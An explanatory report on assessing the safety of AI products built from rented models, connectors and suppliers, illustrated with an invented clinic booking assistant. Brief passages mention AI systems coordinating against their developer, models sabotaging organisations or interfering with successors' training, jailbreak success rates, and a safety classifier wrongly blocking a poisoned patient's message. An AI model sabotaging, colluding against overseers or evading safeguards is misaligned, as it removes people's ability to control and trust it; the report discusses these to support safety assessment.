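# Assessing the safety of AI systems together with the integrators and tools that depend on them

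## What the assessment is and why testing the model alone is not enough

Most people use large AI models through products built by companies other than the model's developer. Such a company rents access to a model, writes instructions for it, connects it to calendars, databases or payment systems, and sells the result to hospitals, banks or shops. Assessing the safety of such a product means judging the model together with the software around it, the outside services it can read or change, and the people who act on its output. The methods come partly from AI developers' tests of their own models and partly from safety engineering, a much older discipline applied to aircraft, reactors and railways.

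An invented product, the booking assistant, illustrates the problem. A company sells 200 clinics an assistant that sorts patients' appointment requests by urgency. Model A, which the company rents from an AI developer, sorts each request, and Model B, from a different developer, checks the sorting. The company's software reaches both models through one open-source gateway library, which is freely available code that passes messages to whichever model the programmer names. Three other pieces of software connect the assistant to the clinic's calendar, patient records and messaging system. The hazard, or situation that could lead to harm, is that the assistant files an urgent request as routine.

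Here is an invented example of how this could happen. A woman who had skin cancer six years ago writes that a sore patch on her shoulder has come back. She doesn't mention the cancer because the clinic already knows about it. The link to the patient records is slow, so it times out after five seconds and returns an empty history, which its specification allows. Model A receives a mild message with a blank record and classifies the request as routine. Model B receives the same message and record and also classifies it as routine. The assistant offers her an appointment in three weeks.

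Both developers had tested their models on thousands of medical questions, with good results. The supplier of the records link had confirmed that it always replies within five seconds, and the gateway's maintainers had confirmed that messages arrive unaltered. All of these results were correct, but none was relevant to what happened to her request. A higher test score for model A would probably not have helped, because the model never received the fact that made the request urgent. A more cautious model might have queried the blank record. But whether model A does so depends on the company's instructions and on how the records link reports a delay, and model A's developer has seen neither.

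Something close to this has happened without any AI. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, described the case in its 2024 report *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*. A patient used an online form to report a skin problem and mentioned a history of skin cancer. A doctor telephoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at that point. While waiting, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse, but did not mention the history again. Administrative staff assumed that a specialist was already following the patient and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a doctor suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery. According to the local investigator, the questions the tool asked, the way it worked with other systems to show past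 history, and its fit with the practice's other processes all contributed. HSSIB did not investigate the incident itself, and it found that general practices under-report such incidents, so the case is an example of how this can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Information can also reach a clinic without reaching a clinician. In September 2025 a man reported about seven hours of chest pain to NHS 111, the English health service's advice line. His practice received a record of the call, but nobody passed it to a clinician or added it to his medical record there, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026).

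### The organisations in the deployment chain

The organisations that stand between the making of a model and its use form the deployment chain. Each has its own part to test.

| Role | What the organisation does | In the booking assistant | What its own tests usually cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops a model and offers it to others | The developers of model A and model B | The model's answers to questions the provider chose |
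| Cloud host | Runs the model on its computers | The owner of the servers, sometimes the provider itself | Speed, availability, security of the servers |
| Integrator | Builds a product on a model it did not develop | The company that sells the assistant | The product, as far as it can see into it |
| Tool supplier | Writes or runs a plug-in, connector, library or service that the AI system calls | The makers of the three links; the gateway's maintainers | Whether the tool meets its specification |
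| Deployer | Uses the finished product in its own work | The 200 clinics | Its own staff and procedures |

One organisation can hold several roles. For example, an integrator that writes its own calendar link is also a tool supplier. No single organisation can assess the product alone, however. Only the integrator handles all the software together, but it cannot inspect the models' internals, and only the clinics know who reads the routine queue and how often.

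### APIs, plug-ins, connectors and the Model Context Protocol

An API (application programming interface) is a published set of requests that one program can send to another, along with the format of the replies. The integrator's software sends the patient's message to model A's API and receives text back, without ever holding a copy of the model.

A plug-in is an add-on that gives an existing program a new function. A connector is software that lets a model read from or act on an outside service, such as the booking assistant's links to calendar, records and messaging. A language model only produces text, so to open a patient's file it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then bases its answer on that result, whether it is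 complete or blank.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. The project's introduction compares MCP to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry consortium that now looks after the standard, describes the host as the application a person uses, the server as the program that supplies data and tools, and the client as the part of the host that deals with one server. If the booking assistant used MCP, the integrator's software would be the host and each connector a server. A server can offer tools (functions such as "book this slot"), resources (data such as a patient's file) and prompts (reusable instruction templates).

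MCP is new but already very common. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and gave it to the foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026, when the fifth version of the specification came out, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month and Claude's own directory listed over 950 servers. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of working products, but an integrator can now choose a connector from a catalogue where it once had to write one. MCP standardises the format of the exchange, so an empty patient history complies if it is formatted correctly.

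### What a safety case is

The assessment ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer and treats the system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. For the booking assistant, the top claim might be that during opening hours at these 200 clinics, no more than 1 urgent request in 10,000 waits in the routine queue for over two hours (all numbers in this example are invented). Smaller claims support it, for instance that the patient's history reaches model A and that staff see an urgent flag in time. Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as test results, logs, or a record of how receptionists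 handled flagged requests. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the integrator tested the assistant on 5,000 old requests and it sorted nearly all of them correctly. That result supports the top claim only if the old requests resemble what patients write now, and only if the test delivered patient histories the way the live connector does, which it did not in the story above.

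A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument, might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with a defeater that begins with "unless" and names unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. For the booking assistant, a defeater would be "unless the records connector returns a blank history when it is slow". Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), while a defeater is open, the claim it touches counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top. The integrator can refute the defeater, for example with logs showing that a slow connector always raises an alarm. If the defeater turns out to be right, the integrator must change the product or the argument. It can also openly accept a remaining doubt.

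The people who write a safety case want the system to pass, so they may overlook problems in their own argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making such arguments more rigorous, describes this confirmation bias as a natural concern and asks for a systematic, documented search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. Regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked compliance. With safety cases, they set goals, and the operator had to argue that its plant or railway met them.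 According to Buhl and colleagues, critics of the old approach objected that rules did not push a developer to examine the safety of its whole system. Relying on passed supplier tests has much the same weakness.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests such as firing birds at engine parts are one step among many. They fault much of the recent work on safety cases for advanced AI for arguing mainly from what evaluators failed to find in a finished model. On their view, the safety case would include the test scores, the integrator's decision to send every request with a missing history to a receptionist, and the plan for monitoring the assistant after release.

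The method is not settled for AI. Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin even in older industries. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concede that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) is safe. The booking assistant's integrator has an easier job because it faces one main hazard in a known setting and can count the errors.

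A safety case concerns one system in one setting. It differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for all its frontier models, setting out which risks it assesses, at what thresholds, and what safeguards follow. A provider could follow its framework fully, find that model A falls below every threshold for helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and still have learned nothing about sore patches on shoulders. Even for the risks a framework covers, following it is not enough for a safety case. Buhl and colleagues also require the developer to justify the thresholds by explaining why a system below them is safe enough.

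### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of safety. Upstream safety concerns the model's general capabilities and tendencies, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a product in its context of use. They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit its force. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

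Upstream evaluators use benchmarks, red teaming (experts trying to make the model misbehave) and trials in realistic conditions to establish what a model can do, how easily users get round its safeguards, and which general weaknesses it has. These findings do not establish the level of risk for a particular product. McDermid and colleagues observe that evaluators report success rates in the tens of percent for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, while safety engineers may demand fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues do not call the models unsafe, because that depends on the use. For the booking assistant, the jailbreak rate may hardly matter, since few patients would attack a booking form, but a one per cent miss rate on vaguely worded symptoms would matter a great deal.

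No provider is likely to test a general-purpose model for every use in advance. Car makers have tried something similar with single parts, under a standard that allows engineers to analyse a component apart from any vehicle. In one case, the component was a flat electric motor that could be placed at each wheel, placed on the rear axle with another at each front wheel, or used to drive only the rear wheels. The analyst had to work through all the possibilities, which proved harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

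Downstream work starts from the hazard and traces its causes. One standard technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applies the prompts "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to each flow in a system. Analysts who apply "omission" to the flow from patient records to model A will identify the blank history within minutes. With "other than", they will identify the possibility of receiving another patient's file, and with "too much", a history so long that the cancer is hard to find in it. No test of model A on its own would have revealed any of these problems.

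But downstream analysis also has a limit, because it cannot show what happens inside the model. Its methods depend on seeing the design and reasoning from faults to consequences, and McDermid and colleagues accept that established methods cannot assess general-purpose AI. An analyst can work out from the design that a blank history leads to the hazard, but not how often model A misjudges a patient who writes in a second language. For that, the integrator needs its own measurements and evidence from the provider, ideally a component safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not currently supply such safety cases to customers.

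McDermid and colleagues propose joining the two kinds of work in one modular case, where the argument about the general-purpose model supports the argument about the system around it. Upstream tests would identify broad ways in which a model goes wrong, and downstream analysts would ask what hazards each could cause in their setting. One example is distributional shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data. This might happen to a self-driving car when French road signs give way to German ones, or to the booking assistant at a clinic whose patients use local words for their symptoms. By their own account, translating general weaknesses into particular hazards is still a research problem, so for now an assessor has to do much of it by hand.

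### The order of the steps

The assessor first sets the boundary of the system and maps its dependencies, then reads the developers' safety frameworks to see what they cover and asks the model provider for evidence. Next, the assessor tests the assembled system, checks every tool and connector, and uses the results to estimate how often components fail together and what such a failure would do to a whole sector. The organisations in the chain then divide responsibility for the safeguards. The integrator puts the safety case together for others to challenge, and someone keeps it valid as models, tools and clinics change.

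## Setting the boundary and mapping the dependencies

The boundary of an assessment separates the parts of a product that the assessor examines from the parts that the product merely relies on. Where it should run depends on the decision at stake, so the assessor writes the decision down first. For the booking assistant, the decision might be whether the integrator may run the assistant on written appointment requests at these 200 clinics, during opening hours, for the next 12 months, with the versions of models A and B that it tested. (Every detail of the example is fictional.)

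Each phrase in the boundary statement narrows the assessment. Telephone calls are out of scope, and so is a request that arrives at midnight, provided somebody makes sure that the assistant holds it until morning. If the integrator later wants to sell the assistant to an emergency department, that is a new decision and needs a new assessment, even if the code stays the same.

### Three lists

The assessor then puts every part of the arrangement, including people and procedures, on one of three lists.

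| List | Booking assistant |
|---|---|
| Assessed | The integrator's software and its instructions to the models; the gateway as the integrator configured it; the three connectors; the way receptionists handle urgent and routine requests |
| Relied on but not assessed | How the two providers trained and maintain their models; the cloud host; the clinics' record-keeping |
| Out of scope | Telephone requests; the doctor's decisions once the patient has an appointment |

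The models have to be split between the two lists. The integrator can test how model A sorts requests inside the assistant, but it can't examine how the provider trained the model or control when the provider changes it. The model's behaviour in the assistant therefore goes on the first list and its inner workings on the second.

Every part that the assessor relies on without examining needs a written assumption and a named person or organisation responsible for making that assumption true. For example, the assumption might be that the cloud host responds within two seconds, and the integrator's operations team would be responsible for monitoring its response times. Suppliers state some assumptions as conditions of use. A component's safety claim depends on these conditions, and the component's user must meet them.

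However hard a part is to assess, it can go out of scope only if its failure could not cause the hazard. The integrator can't audit the record-keeping of 200 clinics, but if a clinic never entered the old cancer diagnosis, model A receives a history that looks harmless, just as it does when the connector times out. Record-keeping therefore stays among the dependencies, with an assumption that somebody can check, for example by sampling 20 records at each clinic.

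### The macrosystem

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early statement of the boundary problem for AI. In its procedure, a developer first defines the "AI macrosystem", which consists of the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people who keep the system working safely. The paper's example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment.

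They use "deployment setting" for the surroundings, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure, and "deployment window" for the period of operation. The booking assistant's deployment window is 12 months. Extending the window would require a reassessment.

The developer next lists the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and splits the macrosystem into subsystems. It assesses each subsystem alone and then looks at what several could do together. Clymer and colleagues had in mind large numbers of AI systems that coordinate against their developer, but the step also applies to a clinic's appointment queue. An assessor who examined each subsystem only on its own could pass the records connector and both models, and miss the blank history.

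Clymer and colleagues write from the developer's perspective and focus on catastrophes, suggesting scales such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They account for customers through assumptions about the system's setting. One sample claim is that companies with access to fine-tune the model (train it further) will follow the terms of service. An integrator sets the boundary differently, with its own software inside and the model's developer outside. The danger is that the developer and the integrator each assume the other is looking after whatever lies near the boundary.

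### Tracing the suppliers' suppliers

A list of direct suppliers covers only the first layer. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes how food manufacturers have long gone further. A manufacturer that finds a contaminated product uses its records to trace the ingredient to a supplier, who can then warn everyone else who received the same batch. Sheh and Geappen observe that most creators of large general-purpose AI models allow little or no tracing up their own supply chains.

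One taxonomy divides the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and separates the roles an organisation can play in each. One organisation may create a model, another host it and a third use it. Programs and infrastructure also have integrators, who set them up, and data has aggregators, who define collections that others may store. This is useful because the company on the contract may fill only one of these roles.

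Sheh and Geappen apply the taxonomy to a hospital that is negotiating for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals with the company that configures the chatbot, but it also depends on whoever wrote the program, whoever hosts it and whoever created the models. Once the chatbot can read admissions and patient records, the hospital becomes a supplier too, because its staff create that data. Such systems often need cleaner data than people do. The 200 clinics are in the same position with the booking assistant.

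The hospital's chatbot also depends on a second model that a buyer could easily miss. When its specialised medical model is unavailable, the chatbot switches to a general one without notifying anybody. A hospital that knows about both models can forbid the switch or require a visible notice. Sheh and Geappen have not yet evaluated whether their taxonomy improves risk management in practice, so for now it is best used as a list of things to look for when drawing up the inventory.

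An assessor has to stop tracing dependencies somewhere, just as a shopper who wants organic ice cream doesn't personally investigate the pesticide on the hay that fed the cow. A workable rule is to continue until a further answer could not change the decision, or until a supplier won't answer, in which case the assessor writes "unknown". For example, the integrator needs to know which cloud runs model B, but the name of the factory that made the cloud's chips is much less useful, since any replacement cloud may well buy from the same factory.

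### What the inventory records

For each component, the inventory should record the supplier, version, permissions, data, host and substitute. Recording the version makes it clear which version a test result applies to. Permissions cover what the component may read, change or send, and whether it may do so without a person's approval. The data field describes what flows in and out and who created it. The substitute is what the product would use if the component became unavailable, with a note on whether anyone has tried it.

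Many software producers already keep part of this record as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a nested list of the components in a program. The general baseline is now *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations and published on 29 July 2026. It replaces a US text from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI and online services. Under it, each component should have its own SBOM, so that readers can trace dependencies from one level to the next. SBOM authors should also mark missing information as unknown.

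The official text for the parts specific to AI is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May as an addition to the general elements. Its seven clusters of entries cover the SBOM document, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The system cluster is probably the most useful to an integrator because it includes data flows between components and the outside services that the system calls.

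The model cluster includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file changes. An author without access to the file should enter the hash as unknown. An integrator that rents its models will nearly always have to do this, because the file stays with the provider or its host. The integrator therefore can't verify for itself that the model it calls today is the one it tested, and must rely on the provider's version label.

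The G7 list covers suppliers, versions and data well, but it mentions permissions only among its examples of security controls and has no entry for a substitute. The working group considered a separate entry for how far a system makes decisions on its own, which would help an assessor judge the damage a compromised system could do. It decided against one because jurisdictions may handle the matter differently. An assessor has to add columns for permissions, substitutes and autonomy by hand.

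The list is voluntary, but it could help organisations meet some obligations under the EU AI Act, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The working group cautions that a bill of materials improves security only if organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The list was also written for cybersecurity, so a complete SBOM for the booking assistant could list the records connector correctly without recording that the connector returns a blank history when it is slow.

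### A public map of who supplies whom

An integrator often has no contract that obliges anyone beyond its direct suppliers to answer its questions. Public records can supply some of the missing information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses them to map a network of organisations in the AI industry.

The researchers started from 36 major model providers. For each month since November 2022, they searched Google for pages about each provider's partnerships, investments and other deals, and used a language model to extract the relationships each page described. Over 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. Most of the analysis uses a stricter set of 4,520 organisations that each appear at least three times in the data, with 37,472 links between them. The researchers tried to check 50 relationships by hand. Of these, 45 matched their sources on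 every field compared, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

The simplest measure of an organisation's position is its degree, the number of links it has. Betweenness measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. Two-hop descendants are the organisations one or two steps downstream. Across the main types of relationship, Google has the highest degree (1,345) and the highest betweenness, while the chip maker NVIDIA has the most two-hop descendants (1,817).

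An organisation's degree, its number of direct links, can badly understate how far a failure might spread. Counting only supply links between organisations, Google has 426 and reaches 1,019 organisations within two steps, while Together AI, a much smaller supplier, has 78 and reaches 877. A supplier with one very large customer reaches all of that customer's customers at the second step, whether or not they use anything that came from the supplier. The number of organisations reached is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many might be affected than to an estimate of how many would be.

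To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists normally apply to market shares. It is the sum of the squared shares of all companies:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with a quarter share each give an HHI of 0.25. If one has 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, the HHI is 0.73. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of companies, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI. It is 4 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second. Cen and colleagues define a company's share as its share of reported relationships, counted month by month. For established links between companies, they found the following.

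| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Effective number | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 | 80.0% |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 85.5% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 71.1% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 84.6% |

The part of the network that covers models contains 1,204 companies but is as concentrated as one with 27.6 equal companies. An integrator that picks two models should not assume that their supply chains are separate. Financial regulators are also concerned with what such concentration means for a whole sector.

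The figure of 27.6 is based on the number of reported relationships, not their strength, so a contract that keeps a company running can count as much as a small trial. Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration. But they searched for 36 providers by name, which gives those providers more links than companies nobody searched for and probably makes the network look more concentrated than it is. They take an effective number below 36 as a sign of good coverage as well as of concentration, but a search that started from 36 makers of hospital software might well give a different result.

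The trend over time is also less clear than they suggest. They report that concentration is rising, and two of their measures support this, but they also cite a rise in the effective number, which by their own definition means less concentration.

The map draws only on public English-language pages, so it leaves out private contracts and pages blocked by paywalls. About 80.1 per cent of the relationships appear in a single document, so one mistaken article could create a link. This figure somewhat overstates the weakness because the researchers count each month separately. A partnership that one newspaper mentions every month would count as a single-document relationship each time. Still, they advise checking any important link against its source.

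For an assessor, the map is most useful as a source of leads. One entry records that IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them, so a company that buys from IBM may depend on OpenAI without having chosen it. Another records that OpenAI serves its models on Google Cloud. The map also links Google and Anthropic through supply relationships in 34 months. An integrator that bought one model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic so that the two would be independent would have good reason to ask both companies which computers its requests run on. The map doesn't include this information, because it shows organisations and not the components, versions or data centres behind a given product.

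### The booking assistant's dependency graph

The integrator's inventory, after two rounds of questions to suppliers, looks like this.

| Component | Supplier | Version | What it reads or may change | Runs on | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Provider A | Fixed, dated March | Reads requests and histories | Cloud host H | None tested |
| Model B | Provider B, through a reseller | Unknown | Reads requests and histories | Cloud host H | Receptionists check by hand |
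| Gateway library | Volunteer maintainers | 4.2 | Handles every message to and from the models | Integrator's servers | Direct calls to each model, after two weeks' work |
| Records connector | Supplier R | 2.1 | Reads histories | Clinics' servers | Staff look up the record |
| Calendar connector | Integrator | 1.8 | Reads the calendar and books slots without approval | Integrator's servers | Staff book by telephone |
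| Messaging connector | Supplier M | 3.0 | Reads requests and sends replies | Unknown | Telephone line |

A request comes in through the messaging connector. The integrator's software fetches the patient's history through the records connector, then sends the request and history through the gateway, first to model A and then to model B. Finally, it books a slot through the calendar connector and replies to the patient.

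Both models depended on host H, but the integrator did not learn this from the first round of questions. Provider A named host H, and provider B named its reseller. The integrator then asked the reseller for its suppliers, and the reseller also named host H.

To find single points of failure, the assessor asks of each component whether a request would still get both a sorting and a separate check if that component stopped. Neither model receives anything if the gateway stops, and neither runs if host H stops. Whether the two models would actually fail together depends on details such as whether they use separate data centres, and the probability of joint failure needs its own estimate.

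A complete stop is easy to notice, and the receptionists can go back to reading requests themselves. The assessor should also work out what happens when each component keeps running but does the wrong thing. Suppose the gateway has a setting that sends a message to the next available model whenever the first choice doesn't answer. If model B is down, model A then checks its own sorting, and the log records a completed check. Or suppose host H slows down and both models time out. If the integrator's software files a request as routine when it receives no answer, an outage that looked like an inconvenience directly causes the hazard.

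This second exercise also identifies the records connector, which removing components one by one would have missed. If the connector is removed, both models still run and the request is still sorted and checked. But if it returns a wrong or blank history, it can mislead both models at once. The integrator still has to vet each connector, but even a well-made one remains a single point of failure here.

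### Signs of a bad boundary

If the inventory names a supplier but not a model version, the test results may not apply to the model in use. The decision about the booking assistant covers the model versions that the integrator tested, yet the inventory lists model B's version as unknown. If provider B replaced the model in May, the April results describe a model that the clinics no longer use, and nobody at the integrator could tell. With the version marked "unknown", the assessor at least knows to ask provider B about it. A reviewer may miss the gap if the entry reads only "model B", because it looks complete.

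An inventory that matches the integrator's invoices is also suspect. The gateway library carries every message, but it would be missing from such an inventory because nobody bills the integrator for it.

The most serious sign is a safeguard that everyone assumes is in place but nobody is responsible for. Suppose the integrator's draft safety case states that clinic staff reread the routine queue within two hours, but no contract mentions this. The clinics bought the assistant partly so that staff could stop reading routine requests, and they believe that model B does the checking. To catch this, the assessor checks who performs each listed safeguard, whether that person knows they are responsible for it, and who would notice if it stopped. If the clinics won't take on the rereading, the integrator has to remove it from the safety case and find another way to catch the requests that both models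 miss.

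## What developers' safety frameworks cover beyond their own models

The booking assistant's integrator relies on two models that it can't examine, and the providers' published safety frameworks provide only a small part of the information it lacks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote them to deal with severe or catastrophic harm from very capable models. An integrator can still learn from the frameworks which questions the provider has taken on and which it has left to its customers.

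### The current documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for what the company calls catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic addresses other harms through a separate usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

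OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, relates the company's practices to new legal requirements in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document, it described the first as still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

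Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks from the most powerful capabilities of frontier models. An independent summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement overall but its new governance section thin. It also notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

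| Developer | Document | Version and date | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | How safety and security practices fit new legal requirements |
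| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities of frontier models |

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a safety case that cites "Anthropic's framework" without a version number could refer to any of several texts.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic risk" in the EU's sense, to mean large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. It lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control under that heading. The term may mislead readers from finance or engineering, who might expect it to cover cases such as many clinics failing on the same day because they share a supplier.

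### Five questions to put to a framework

Integrators should read a provider's framework with their own products in mind. The table below applies five questions to Anthropic's policy, and an assessor can apply the same questions to any other provider's policy.

| Does the assessment cover… | What Anthropic's version 3.4 contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| products that API customers build? | Regular reports on the risks of all publicly deployed models | The risks of any particular product |
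| versions that customers fine-tune? | Recommended protection against unauthorised changes to a model | Changes that a customer makes with permission |
| resale through clouds? | An internal review of major contracts, such as deployment partnerships | Which safeguards a reseller must keep |
| connected tools? | A threshold for widely trusted systems with extensive access to sensitive assets | The tools that customers connect |
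| several systems failing together? | A comparison with competitors' models, in some circumstances | Failures that several systems share |

The entry on resale could understate what happens in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, checks that major contracts are consistent with it. Those contracts may well require a cloud host to keep particular safeguards in place. An integrator can't read the contracts, so it has to ask the host.

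The last row needs some explanation because Anthropic does write about risk to "the ecosystem", by which it means the combined risk from all AI developers. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already create similar dangers, it commits to publishing a comparison with those competitors. Such a comparison might show that a model adds little to the dangerous knowledge already available, but it would not help determine whether two models would stop working at the same time if their shared cloud host failed.

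Anthropic reports on its models every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report claims that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through use inside Anthropic, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. The booking assistant's integrator gets no estimate from this claim of anything that could go wrong in a clinic, though the ordering may be sensible for catastrophic risks, since a model used inside the company could interfere with the training of its successors.

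Anthropic promises to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports and to disclose them, generally in a later report. A customer that relied only on these reports could wait around half a year to learn of a change that had affected its product from the first day.

A cloud host may have its own framework. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, develop models and also host other companies' models. An assessor would first need to establish whether the host's framework applies to every model on the service or only to those the host developed. If it applies only to the host's own models, the integrator would have to rely on provider B's framework for model B, and on whatever the host and the reseller agree to put in writing.

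### Which safeguards travel with the model

A safeguard protects a product only if users' exchanges with the model pass through it. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Others are separate programs, or procedures at the company that sells access to the model.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | When a cloud host resells the model | When anyone can download the weights |
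|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests | In the weights | Comes with the model | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies | In the service that provides access | Depends on whether the host runs them | Absent unless the new operator adds them |
| Account checks | At the company that sells access | Depend on the host's own checks | Absent |
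| Monitoring for misuse | Wherever someone can read the traffic | Depends on who may read it | Absent unless the new operator does it |
| Restricted-access programmes | In contracts and account settings | Work only if the host applies the same limits | Impossible to enforce |

Much of a provider's protection can come from outside the model's weights. In a plan from October 2024 that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls suited to the expected users, classifiers that filter requests and replies immediately, slower monitoring that examines replies in more depth, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. Partners with a good reason could get adjusted safeguards, but Anthropic would first vet how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use would be, which would partly make up for the weaker filter. The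 company also listed consistency across platforms among the areas that needed more research, a concern for any integrator that buys through a reseller.

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. If an integrator measured how well Mythos 5.1 recognises urgent symptoms, the result would probably apply to Fable 5.1 as well, as long as no safeguard intervened. A measurement of how often the product refuses or blocks requests would not apply to both, because that depends partly on the safeguards.

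GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. If a security company in that group tested a product using its own account and then sold the product to customers with ordinary accounts, it would have tested a version those customers could not buy.

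Monitoring varies by channel too. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in all internal settings where the models use tools. It therefore doesn't commit to monitoring every external product that uses tools. An integrator with three connectors should ask whether OpenAI monitors its account and what the monitors are designed to detect, since a monitor for cyberattacks won't detect a badly sorted appointment request.

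A safeguard can also cause the hazard. Suppose a farm worker writes to a clinic that he has been dizzy and sweating since he mixed a pesticide that morning. The provider's classifier, meant to stop people making chemical weapons, blocks the message, and model A returns no answer. If the integrator's software files unanswered requests as routine, the block delays his treatment for poisoning. The integrator might miss this problem if it tested through one channel and the clinics used another with a stricter classifier.

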